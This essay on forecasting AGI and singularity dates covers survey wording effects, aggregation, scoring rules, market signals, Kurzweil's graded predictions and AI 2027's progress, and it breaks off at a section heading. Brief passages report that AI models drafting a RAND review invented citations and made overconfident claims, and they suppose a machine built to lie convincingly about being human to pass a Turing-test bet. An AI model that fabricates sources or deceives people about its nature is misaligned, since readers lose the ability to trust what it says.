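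Researchers who don't respond could also skew the dates. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains that the invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress" and that respondents are paid. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond and expected machine intelligence sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

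Each survey also reaches a largely different set of people, so the date can change without anyone changing their mind. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey that questioned some of the 2016 respondents again. Their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. The large move towards earlier dates came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release.

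### How wording moves the date

Half the respondents in each survey estimated how many years it would take for the chance that machine intelligence had arrived to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of arrival within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the first group's answers put the 50% chance at 17 years, in 2040, and the second group's put it at 34 years, in 2057. Someone with settled beliefs would give consistent answers to both questions.

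One possible reason is that a question about the next 50 years makes a 50-year wait seem normal. The 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined date between 2022 and 2023. That shift was still real, because both surveys used both versions of the question. Even the longer 2023 answer, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

The gap between tasks and occupations is harder to explain. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Yet in every survey, the date for occupations has been 56 to 104 years later than the date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference to economic deployment, which takes time after a machine can do the work. But the survey told both groups to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so this can't be right unless many respondents ignored the instruction.

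Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. They point out that before answering the occupation question, people estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing the hardest job to automate probably leads people to give a later date for all jobs. If so, people who answer the task question may be forgetting the hard cases, and 2042 is too early to represent what they would believe on reflection.

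### From many curves to one year

The survey can report 2047 even if no respondent gave that year. Each person gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and the researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution, often used for waiting times) to the three points. They then average everyone's curves and report the year when the average reaches 50%. The example below does this for three invented respondents.

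| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Researcher B | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Researcher C | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Average | 23% | 44% | 55% |

The average reaches 50% in about 2045, five years after researcher B's median, which is the middle one. Without researcher C, it would reach 50% in 2035. A minority who think machine intelligence is very far off can therefore delay the group's date considerably. Taking the median of the individual medians would give them less influence. Both methods are valid, but they measure different things. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgement.

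A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of average opinion, but it doesn't make that opinion more accurate. AI Impacts itself lists unreliable predictions among the survey's main weaknesses. The answers vary so widely that most of them must be far from correct, although their average could still be good.

These are also not dates for a singularity, because the typical respondent takes an intelligence explosion seriously but doesn't expect one immediately after high-level machine intelligence. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance that it would exist within thirty. The median respondent also gave about an even chance that one argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct, namely that AI research done by AI would make technological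 progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

### A standing panel and an open crowd

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, which makes it easier to tell who has changed their mind. Between April and May 2026 it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

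Both groups gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the experts' chances fall to roughly 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and their median moves to around 2057. These adjusted figures are approximate because the medians for different questions can come from different people.

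Another question put to the panel was closer to the singularity and used the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture is at level 9, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%.

A median also doesn't show how unsure each forecaster is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Knowing which expert to trust would therefore still leave about half of the variation.

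Volunteers on Metaculus forecast dates for two questions about general AI. The easier one asks about a "weakly general" system, which has to pass a fairly easy Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play, all as a single system. The harder question, about the "first general AI system", also requires the system to assemble a model car. Sarma and colleagues report that dates based on criteria like these moved from about 50 years away to about five years away by 2025.

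Since then the date for weakly general AI has moved later, reaching August 2028 in the July 2026 question list, although AI improved a great deal in that time. The date can move later without the crowd becoming more pessimistic. If forecasters always think there is an even chance of arrival in the next two years, their date moves a year later every year. The criteria may also contribute, because someone has to run four old tests on one system and AI companies have little reason to do so. The question could therefore stay open long after systems are able to pass.

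The most recent poll gives much earlier dates. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October. Of these, 22% thought that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The median answer is three to five years, or roughly 2029 to 2031. The sample is small, and the poll's definition of AGI is much easier to meet than the panel's. It only requires a system to match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it wasn't trained for.

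### Definitions or facts?

When one researcher says that AGI already exists and another predicts it for 2050, much of the gap must come from how they define AGI, because both can try the same systems today.

Forecasters can separate the two kinds of disagreement by varying either the question or the respondents and keeping the other the same. AI Impacts put the task and occupation questions to different, randomly chosen groups of respondents, so the 56-year gap between the task and occupation forecasts in its latest survey comes from the questions and not from who answered them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked three different groups the same question, which was when an AI would first complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success on METR's test. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. METR's score determines the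 answer, so the nine-year range reflects different beliefs about AI progress.

Clearer definitions would therefore narrow the range of dates but not eliminate it. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### Scoring a forecast

A proper scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts under which stating one's real belief gives the best expected score. The Brier score, the best-known example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Stating 70% gives an expected score of

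0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, and 0.25 for stating either 90% or 50%. Without the squaring, the rule would reward exaggeration, because the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%.

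For a forecast about dates, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the same idea to every possible deadline. Let F(t) be the forecaster's probability that the event happens by time t, and let H(t) be 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

This method adds up the Brier scores for "Will it happen by 2030?", "Will it happen by 2031?" and so on, giving a result in years. The table compares two forecasters who both centre a bell curve on 2045, a confident one with a standard deviation of 2 years and an unsure one with a standard deviation of 15.

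| The event happens in | Confident forecaster | Unsure forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| 2045 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The confident forecaster does better if the event comes within about five and a half years of 2045 and worse otherwise. If a forecast gives a single year with no uncertainty, its CRPS is the number of years it is off by. Treated that way, Kurzweil's 2045 would score 0 if the singularity came that year and 10 if it came in 2035.

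Pretending to be more or less confident worsens a forecaster's expected score, where lower is better. A forecaster who believes in the wide curve expects a score of 8.5 from publishing it and 10.9 from publishing the narrow one. A forecaster who believes in the narrow curve expects 1.1 from publishing it and 3.6 from publishing the wide one.

A singularity can happen only once, and a confident forecaster might score well on it by luck. Telling skill from luck takes many scored questions. Some scoring can start before a singularity, because each deadline that passes settles whether the predicted event happened by then. The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. If 2027 ends without it, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01, while a forecast of 50% would get 0.25.

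#### Are the digits worth anything?

A numerical forecast such as 60% can carry more information than "probably". Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues showed this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics. They rounded the forecasts to a few broad categories, like the verbal expressions that intelligence analysts use, and scored them again. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

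The result held for both the tournament's shorter and longer questions, but even the longer ones covered only months. Those forecasters also had practice and regular feedback, while most surveyed AI researchers have had neither. Nobody can run the same test on AGI forecasts until many of them have resolved. For now, the 17-year effect of wording suggests that the difference between 2042 and 2047 provides little information about when AGI will arrive, though the direction of change may provide some.

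### Testing judgement before the date arrives

The most direct early test is to score related questions that resolve soon. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its spring survey, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's test was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, while superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was 6 minutes longer than the public's year-end forecast and 18 minutes short of the experts'.

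Comparing short-run and long-run answers can also reveal inconsistency. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months. The same experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours by mid-2030 implies a doubling only every 34 months. The experts may have had a reason to expect an abrupt slowdown, or answered the second question without thinking about the first.

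This test is limited because skill at short-run questions may not carry over to long-run ones. Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores well by extending the current trend and still be wrong about whether that trend leads to AGI. When the institute graded the short-run questions from a tournament it held in 2022, participants' accuracy had no clear relationship with how dangerous they thought AI would be in the long run.

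#### Conditional questions

A conditional question makes the link between the near and distant future explicit. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider long timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the first of these happens by the end of 2027 and a 30% chance of AGI by 2035. If the forecaster's chance of AGI rises to 60% when the indicator appears, it has to fall to 10% when it doesn't, because

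0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%

That would be a very informative indicator. If the two conditional answers were 32% and 29%, it would hardly be worth watching. Forecasters using this method commit in advance to how they would change their minds, which makes it harder to explain away bad news later. But only one of the two conditions comes true, so nobody can score the forecast for the other.

Good indicators have been hard to find. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The researchers asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to look for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their views closer. After weeks of discussion, the worried group still put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century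 at about 20%, and the sceptics at about 0.1%. The best question they found, whether independent testers would discover dangerous abilities such as self-replication, was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

The study was small, with 22 participants, and it examined risk rather than dates. Its result is still discouraging, because the participants were trying to find evidence that would settle the matter. They did establish that much of their disagreement was about how quickly the world would change over the coming decades, which no event before 2030 could resolve.

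#### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring lets researchers score forecasts without waiting for the real outcome. Two groups of skilled forecasters each try to predict the other group's median forecast, and researchers can score everyone once both groups have answered. If the groups can't communicate, forecasters can usually best predict the other group's median by following the evidence. Ezra Karger and colleagues tested the idea in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) on questions whose answers soon became known. Forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for matching the real outcome.

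The method fails when a forecaster knows something the others don't. An employee who has seen an unreleased model and privately expects AGI in 2029 would score best by answering 2047 if the other group is likely to say 2047. The method also doesn't penalize mistakes that both groups share. Both problems are serious for AGI, because companies hold much of the best evidence and there is no earlier case to correct a shared error.

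#### Interest rates

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so some economists look for their expectations in market prices. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In the simplest version,

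r = ρ + γg + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to someone who is getting richer, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% a year gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Long-term real rates were low when the three economists wrote, and they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years.

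That conclusion is too strong if investors think an explosion is possible but unlikely. Suppose growth is 2% for 25 years and then jumps to 30% for five. If investors were certain of this, the formula would put the thirty-year rate at 7.7%. If they gave it a 10% chance, the rate would be only about 3.3%, compared with 3% if they expected no explosion. Government borrowing or central bank policy can easily move rates by more than that 0.3-point difference.

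The direct evidence also fits the theory poorly. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields typically fell. In their model, that means investors either lowered their growth expectations or thought extreme outcomes less likely. Interest rates provide a check on what people with money at stake believe, but they can't yet be used to distinguish a forecast of 2035 from one of 2050.

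### RAND's critique

All these tests are substitutes for checking AGI forecasts against outcomes. In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration, and that influential models lack independent validation. They want outsiders to challenge the main assumptions, vary the inputs and compare predictions with outcomes, as happens with climate models and economic projections. In the best-known check of this kind so far, criticism from a physicist who writes a blog led the AI Futures Project to correct its timelines model.

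The review is less cautious about agreement between methods. Surveys, prediction markets and computing models have all moved towards earlier dates, and the review treats this as a stronger signal on the grounds that the methods are independent. They are only partly independent, because the people who answer surveys, bet on AGI and build models all saw ChatGPT appear, and many follow the same benchmarks. A misleading benchmark could therefore move every method in the same direction.

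OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of the RAND review from the researchers' outlines, according to its introduction. The researchers checked and revised the drafts, which contained invented citations, outdated facts and overconfident claims. They are confident that no remaining error affects their conclusions. The review still wrongly states that "full automation of labor" requires deployment, though a human could have made the same mistake.

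None of this undermines the review's central criticism, which anyone can check by looking for AGI forecasts that have resolved. But the review also recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, which seems inconsistent with using models built by three of those organisations to draft it.

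## How have earlier dated predictions turned out?

Some dated predictions about technology are now old enough to grade. Graders first have to decide which sentences count as predictions, how to read vague words, and whether a prediction that comes true late still counts. These decisions can affect the grade more than the facts do. Published estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy range from 3% to 94%.

### Counting, wording and lateness

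Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for 2009. He first counted 108 of them and judged 94% correct. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 and judged 86% correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, split the same predictions into 172 statements and had volunteers grade them for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013).

Splitting a passage into separate predictions can change its score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. This appears as two predictions in Armstrong's list. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so a failed forecast about roads scored 50%.

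Vaguely worded predictions are harder to judge. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that computers would disappear by 2010, in the sense that they would become too small and common to notice. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* objects that computers had already disappeared in this loose sense when he made the prediction, since smartphones and pocket computers were on sale. If he meant something stronger, he was wrong, and if he meant only that devices would get smaller and more popular, almost anyone could have predicted it.

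Armstrong published his instructions to the volunteers in a companion post, *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*. He told them to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. He also told them not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt, because hindsight makes it easy to find an event that fits. But they had to accept trivial predictions as true, so the exercise measured accuracy without considering how hard each prediction was to make.

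Graders also disagree about how to judge lateness. Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. One critic called this "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil replied that it was off by only a few years, because IBM was building a machine of that speed for 2012. Both were describing the same error, which can be measured in speed or in years. The fastest computer in late 2010 was about one-eighth as fast as IBM's planned machine, a gap of three years if speeds double every year.

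Measuring the error in years is more useful to someone who wants to know when a technology will arrive. Three years is still a large miss for a forecast made little more than a decade ahead. Kurzweil counted 12 late predictions as "essentially correct".

Kurzweil defends this by imagining that a computer first passes the Turing test in 2033, four years after his date. He would lose his bet with Kapor, but he thinks his vision of the future would still be right, because his critics expect such a machine to take centuries or never arrive. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks it impossible, but it doesn't support the accuracy of his dates, since anyone who predicts something that eventually happens could say the same.

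### Kurzweil's grades

The table shows five gradings of Kurzweil's predictions. The figures for 2019 come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, which in 2020 reported the second round of volunteer grading that Armstrong organized.

| Grader | Predictions for | Statements | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% "partially correct" |
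| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu, 2022 | 1985 to 2019 | 59 | 7% | 93% |

In Armstrong's first round, nine volunteers each graded between 10 and 172 statements on a five-point scale from true to false, making 531 assessments in total. Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years, so anything that had happened by the end of 2011 counted. A separate group on Youtopia, a website where volunteers earn points for good deeds, made 204 assessments and graded more harshly. Armstrong had told his own volunteers to judge each statement independently, but the Youtopia group didn't get that instruction, so some of them may have marked a statement false because the one before it was false.

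Even allowing for this, it is hard to see how Kurzweil reached 86%. He had predicted that most text would be created by speech recognition, and he graded this "partially correct" while acknowledging that it had not happened. A popular dictation app had appeared in December 2009, and he expected more people to use it. He had also predicted continued economic expansion, but 2009 was a year of deep recession. According to The New Atlantis, Alex Knapp of Forbes reviewed the predictions for that year and found most of them wrong.

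Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. He argued that even 30% accuracy is better than chance, because a specific prediction can be wrong in far more ways than it can be right. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh reached much the same conclusion in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014).

The predictions for 2019 did worse. Armstrong's 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments, and 52% of these were "false" without qualification. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, which they rated false. All five were about virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance. Kurzweil had predicted, for instance, that convincing artificial touch would be widely available. The volunteers gave their highest accuracy rating to his prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue.

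The lowest grade in the table comes from the programmer Dan Luu, who in 2022 reviewed the records of several well-known futurists. For Kurzweil, he used a list of predictions on Wikipedia and found that 4 of 59 had come true, or 7 of 62 if he included some doubtful cases. He read every prediction literally. For example, he marked wrong the prediction that neural networks and genetic algorithms would both be in wide use by 2019 because it required both, although neural networks were by then the main method in AI. He also left out several predictions about computing power, the subject on which Kurzweil's method should work best, because he considered calculations per second a meaningless way to compare machines.

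#### How to add up the votes

Luu thinks Armstrong's figures overstate the predictions' accuracy. Luu averaged the grades for each of the 105 statements about 2019, where 1 meant true and 5 meant false. Only 3 statements had averages that rounded to "true", which suggests an accuracy of 3% rather than the 12% Armstrong got by counting individual votes.

But averaging makes extreme grades rare. If seven graders call a statement true and three call it false, its average is 2.2, which rounds to "weakly true". The same effect reduces the share of false statements from 52% to about 30%. The 3% figure therefore mostly reflects how seldom volunteers agree.

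Luu also objects that volunteers skipped statements, so a total of their votes means little. This matters less than he suggests. In 2020 volunteers completed 86% of all possible assessments. In 2013 they completed only 34%, but each worked through a randomly ordered list, and Armstrong found just three departures from the order. The 2013 sample is small, but there is no sign that volunteers chose the predictions they liked.

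#### Easy and hard predictions

These percentages don't account for how difficult each prediction was. In Luu's review, the economist Bryan Caplan has a perfect record, largely because he bets against people who make extreme claims. Someone who predicts every year that the world will not end will also have a very good record, despite being wrong in the year it does end.

Luu points out that Kurzweil's few successes on the Wikipedia list were mostly safe predictions of this kind, such as no global economic collapse and wide use of cochlear implants. A forecaster who makes bold predictions deserves some allowance for a low success rate, but only if some of the bold ones come true. Kurzweil has a few bold predictions that came true outside Luu's list. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

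### Why graders disagree about cables

In his twelfth prediction for 2009, Kurzweil wrote "Cables are disappearing" and said that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would communicate by short-distance wireless technology.

Kurzweil graded his prediction about cables disappearing as correct. He said he had not claimed they would be completely gone, and that more and more devices were using Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. Armstrong, who graded a small sample of the predictions himself before recruiting volunteers, saw cables all over his office and rated this one weakly true. Luu marked it wrong, adding that cables had not come close to disappearing even by 2022.

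Kurzweil and Luu hardly disagree about the facts. Kurzweil reads "are disappearing" as describing a trend, so that any steady growth in wireless devices makes it true, while Luu reads it as describing what a typical desk would look like. The rest of the prediction supports Luu's reading, because it lists particular devices and uses the present tense without "some" or "increasingly". Wireless mice were common in 2009, but nearly all desktop displays still had a cable.

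Luu also worked from Wikipedia's shorter summary, which mentions only that computer peripherals use wireless communication. This makes the claim sound more sweeping than it does in Kurzweil's list. A grader who relies on a summary may be judging the summarizer's wording instead of the original prediction.

If Kurzweil had predicted that more than half of the displays sold in the United States in 2009 would be wireless, the prediction would have been unambiguous and clearly wrong.

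### Is Kurzweil simply early?

Some readers of Kurzweil think he predicts the right things but dates them too early. This idea has at least two versions, which lead to very different corrections. If everything arrives ten years later than he expects, human-level AI moves from 2029 to 2039 and the singularity from 2045 to 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, the delay is longer for predictions made further ahead. Human-level AI, which he predicted in 1999 for 2029, would arrive in 2059, and the singularity, which he predicted in 2005 for 2045, would arrive in 2085.

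His grades fell from 42% for 2009 to 24% for 2019, which is consistent with errors growing as predictions look further ahead. The comparison is rough because different volunteers graded different statements. No single correction to his dates fits the individual cases well. The chess prediction came true early, translation software became useful within a few years of his date, and convincing virtual touch is still missing.

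In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016, Luu found, he expected this in 2029, 18 years later than he had first predicted. The prediction was off partly because Kurzweil put the current gain at almost half a year per year, when according to Luu it was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

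He has not moved his 2029 or 2045 dates in this way, which makes them easier to test. His hardware forecast, however, was already about six years behind by 2023.

### Dated predictions of human-level AI

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the field began. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The same year, I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the century. Simon was wrong. Good's forecast is harder to grade, because events given a 55% chance, for example, should still fail to happen 45% of the time.

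Armstrong and Sotala collected dated predictions about AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Their database included 95 statements about AI that gave a date or a range they could convert to one. The experts disagreed widely. The most common prediction, regardless of when it was made, was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

That pattern is suspicious because twenty years is close enough to interest an audience and far enough away that few people will remember to check. If each generation of forecasters puts AI twenty years ahead, we learn little from their forecasts about when it will arrive.

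Several current dates still fall in this range. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians of 2047 and 2050 were 21 and 24 years away when the panel gave them. Kurzweil's 2045 was 21 years away when he repeated it in 2024, but it was 40 years away when he first published it, so he can't have chosen it for being twenty years away. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for the next year or two fall outside the range, which doesn't make them right but does make them much easier to check.

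#### The correction

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that they could not distinguish experts' predictions from non-experts'. Many people took this as evidence that AI researchers have no special knowledge of when AI will arrive. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced the finding to a mistake in how Armstrong and Sotala had built and interpreted a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her.

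The correction removes a reason to dismiss experts, but it doesn't show that they predict well, because almost none of the dates that had passed by 2012 could have been right, whoever gave them. A difference between the two groups' dates would show only that they disagree. Nobody can tell which group is more accurate until human-level AI arrives.

#### Company leaders

People who run technology companies have missed dates too. Elon Musk, who leads Tesla, told the *New York Times* in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024, after founding the AI company xAI, he said in an interview that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the following year, and within two years at the latest. The first deadline passed in July 2025 and the second in April 2026.

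AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that no human had solved, but Musk's claim was about intelligence in general. In November 2026 even the AI Futures Project, which expects very fast progress, still treated AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks as a future event.

Musk's dates have so far been wrong by less than Simon's, and these misses don't mean that the next date from a company must also be wrong. Sarma and colleagues noted in early 2026 that some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years, so the earliest of those dates is early 2027.

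### How accurate are forecasts made decades ahead?

Famous misses can't show how accurate long-range forecasts usually are, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, looked for systematic evidence about forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but found too little of good quality to reach a confident conclusion. Most old forecasts were too vague to grade, and few forecasters had stated a probability. Graders also rarely compared the forecasts with those from a simple alternative method, so they couldn't tell whether a high score reflected skill or easy questions.

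Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) avoided most of these problems in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, they asked people for the probability that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that national borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022 they could score all the answers.

Specialists did better than generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting border changes. Accuracy also declined faster for border changes the further ahead the forecasts were. Long-range forecasting is therefore not hopeless, and knowledge of a subject can help.

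This result is hard to apply to AGI. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely, so a forecaster could do fairly well by starting from how often such changes had happened before. Someone forecasting AGI has no earlier cases from which to work out such a rate.

Forecasters can at least make their own predictions easier to grade. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, running to 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) began his yearly self-assessments. Brooks grades himself, as Kurzweil did, but he announced the dates and the yearly check together, so readers can see how each prediction is doing long before 2050 and would notice if he stopped counting the failed ones.

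### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts of AI's performance on tests have often underestimated progress, the opposite of Kurzweil's error. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave, on average, a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by 2025. Experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

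A forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 when the event happens, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84. One such result could be bad luck.

The errors have continued, however. The institute's experts gave a median forecast of 14% for the best 2026 score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a collection of very difficult programming-contest problems. One model has already scored 33% on one of the benchmark's problem sets. A single set contains few hard problems, so the score on the next set could differ a lot, but it would have to fall by more than half to match the forecast. By May, METR's 80% time horizon had nearly reached the panel's forecast for the end of 2026.

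These failures are linked, because someone who underestimates the general pace of AI will be wrong about mathematics, programming and time horizons together. The three results are good evidence that many forecasters have underestimated how fast AI's performance on tests would improve, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

Kurzweil was often closer on whether a technology would exist than on whether people would use it. By 2009, speech recognition worked well enough to become a popular app, but most people kept typing. Smart glasses existed, but hardly anyone wore them. A forecaster could therefore predict AI's capabilities too late and its effects on daily life too early. How these errors would affect a singularity date depends on whether the forecaster means a capable machine in a laboratory or a transformed society.

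### How AI 2027 is doing

*AI 2027* made enough specific claims about 2025 for its authors to start grading it early. They calculated that the quantities they had forecast moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025, which amounts to just under eight months of predicted progress in a year. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

Two of the scenario's benchmark forecasts were too early. The first was that AI agents would score 85% by the middle of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best models released that August scored about 75%. The second was that they would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of using a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed that level in November, a few months late.

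The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 23 months become 35, which moves the arrival to March 2028. At 75%, they become 31, which moves it to around the start of November 2027. This arithmetic assumes that the pace stays the same, but progress in the scenario speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. A small early delay could therefore grow, or a faster feedback loop could make up for it.

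The authors chose the metrics and did the grading themselves, as Kurzweil did when he scored his own predictions at 86%. Their grade is more believable because they reported an unflattering result, that the scenario was running behind, and because most of the quantities have published values, so an outsider can repeat the calculation.

METR's investigation of Anthropic provides a partial outside check on the scenario, in which the leading company's AI is doubling the pace of algorithmic progress by late 2026 and a new model triples it in January 2027. METR's estimates imply that algorithmic progress at Anthropic was sped up by a factor of roughly 2.4 in October 2026, so the scenario is about on schedule on that measure. But the estimates are uncertain enough that Anthropic could be well behind that schedule.

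A single percentage also hides large differences in accuracy between the scenario's claims. A scenario that was 20% too fast on benchmarks and completely wrong about politics would get a good grade if graders counted only benchmarks. The pace figure helps adjust the predicted date of the superhuman coder, but it is much less useful for judging what the scenario says will happen afterwards.

### Predictions that are still open

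Vinge's window for greater-than-human intelligence, 2005 to 2030, has four years left. Nothing clearly qualified before 2005, so his lower bound has held up. If nothing qualifies by the end of 2030, he will have been wrong to some degree, but nobody can calculate a score because he didn't give a probability.

#### The Turing-test bet

In 2002, Kurzweil bet Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. They put up $20,000 between them, and the money, with interest, goes to a foundation the winner chooses.

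Their rules call for three human judges and three human volunteers, who try to seem more human than the computer. Each judge has a two-hour typed conversation with the computer and with each volunteer. To pass, the computer has to be judged a person by at least two of the three judges. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or exceed the median ranks of two of the three volunteers.

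The bet's test is far harder than the ones AI has already passed. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people talk with a human and an AI at the same time for five minutes and then pick out the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, people picked it as the human 73% of the time. In the bet, the computer would have to pass as human for six hours in total, with judges who can prepare and who know what is at stake.

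Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is still open, and Kurzweil could lose for a reason that has little to do with intelligence. AI companies train their systems to admit that they are machines, so he will lose unless somebody builds one that lies about it convincingly and then organizes the test.

#### OpenAI's research intern

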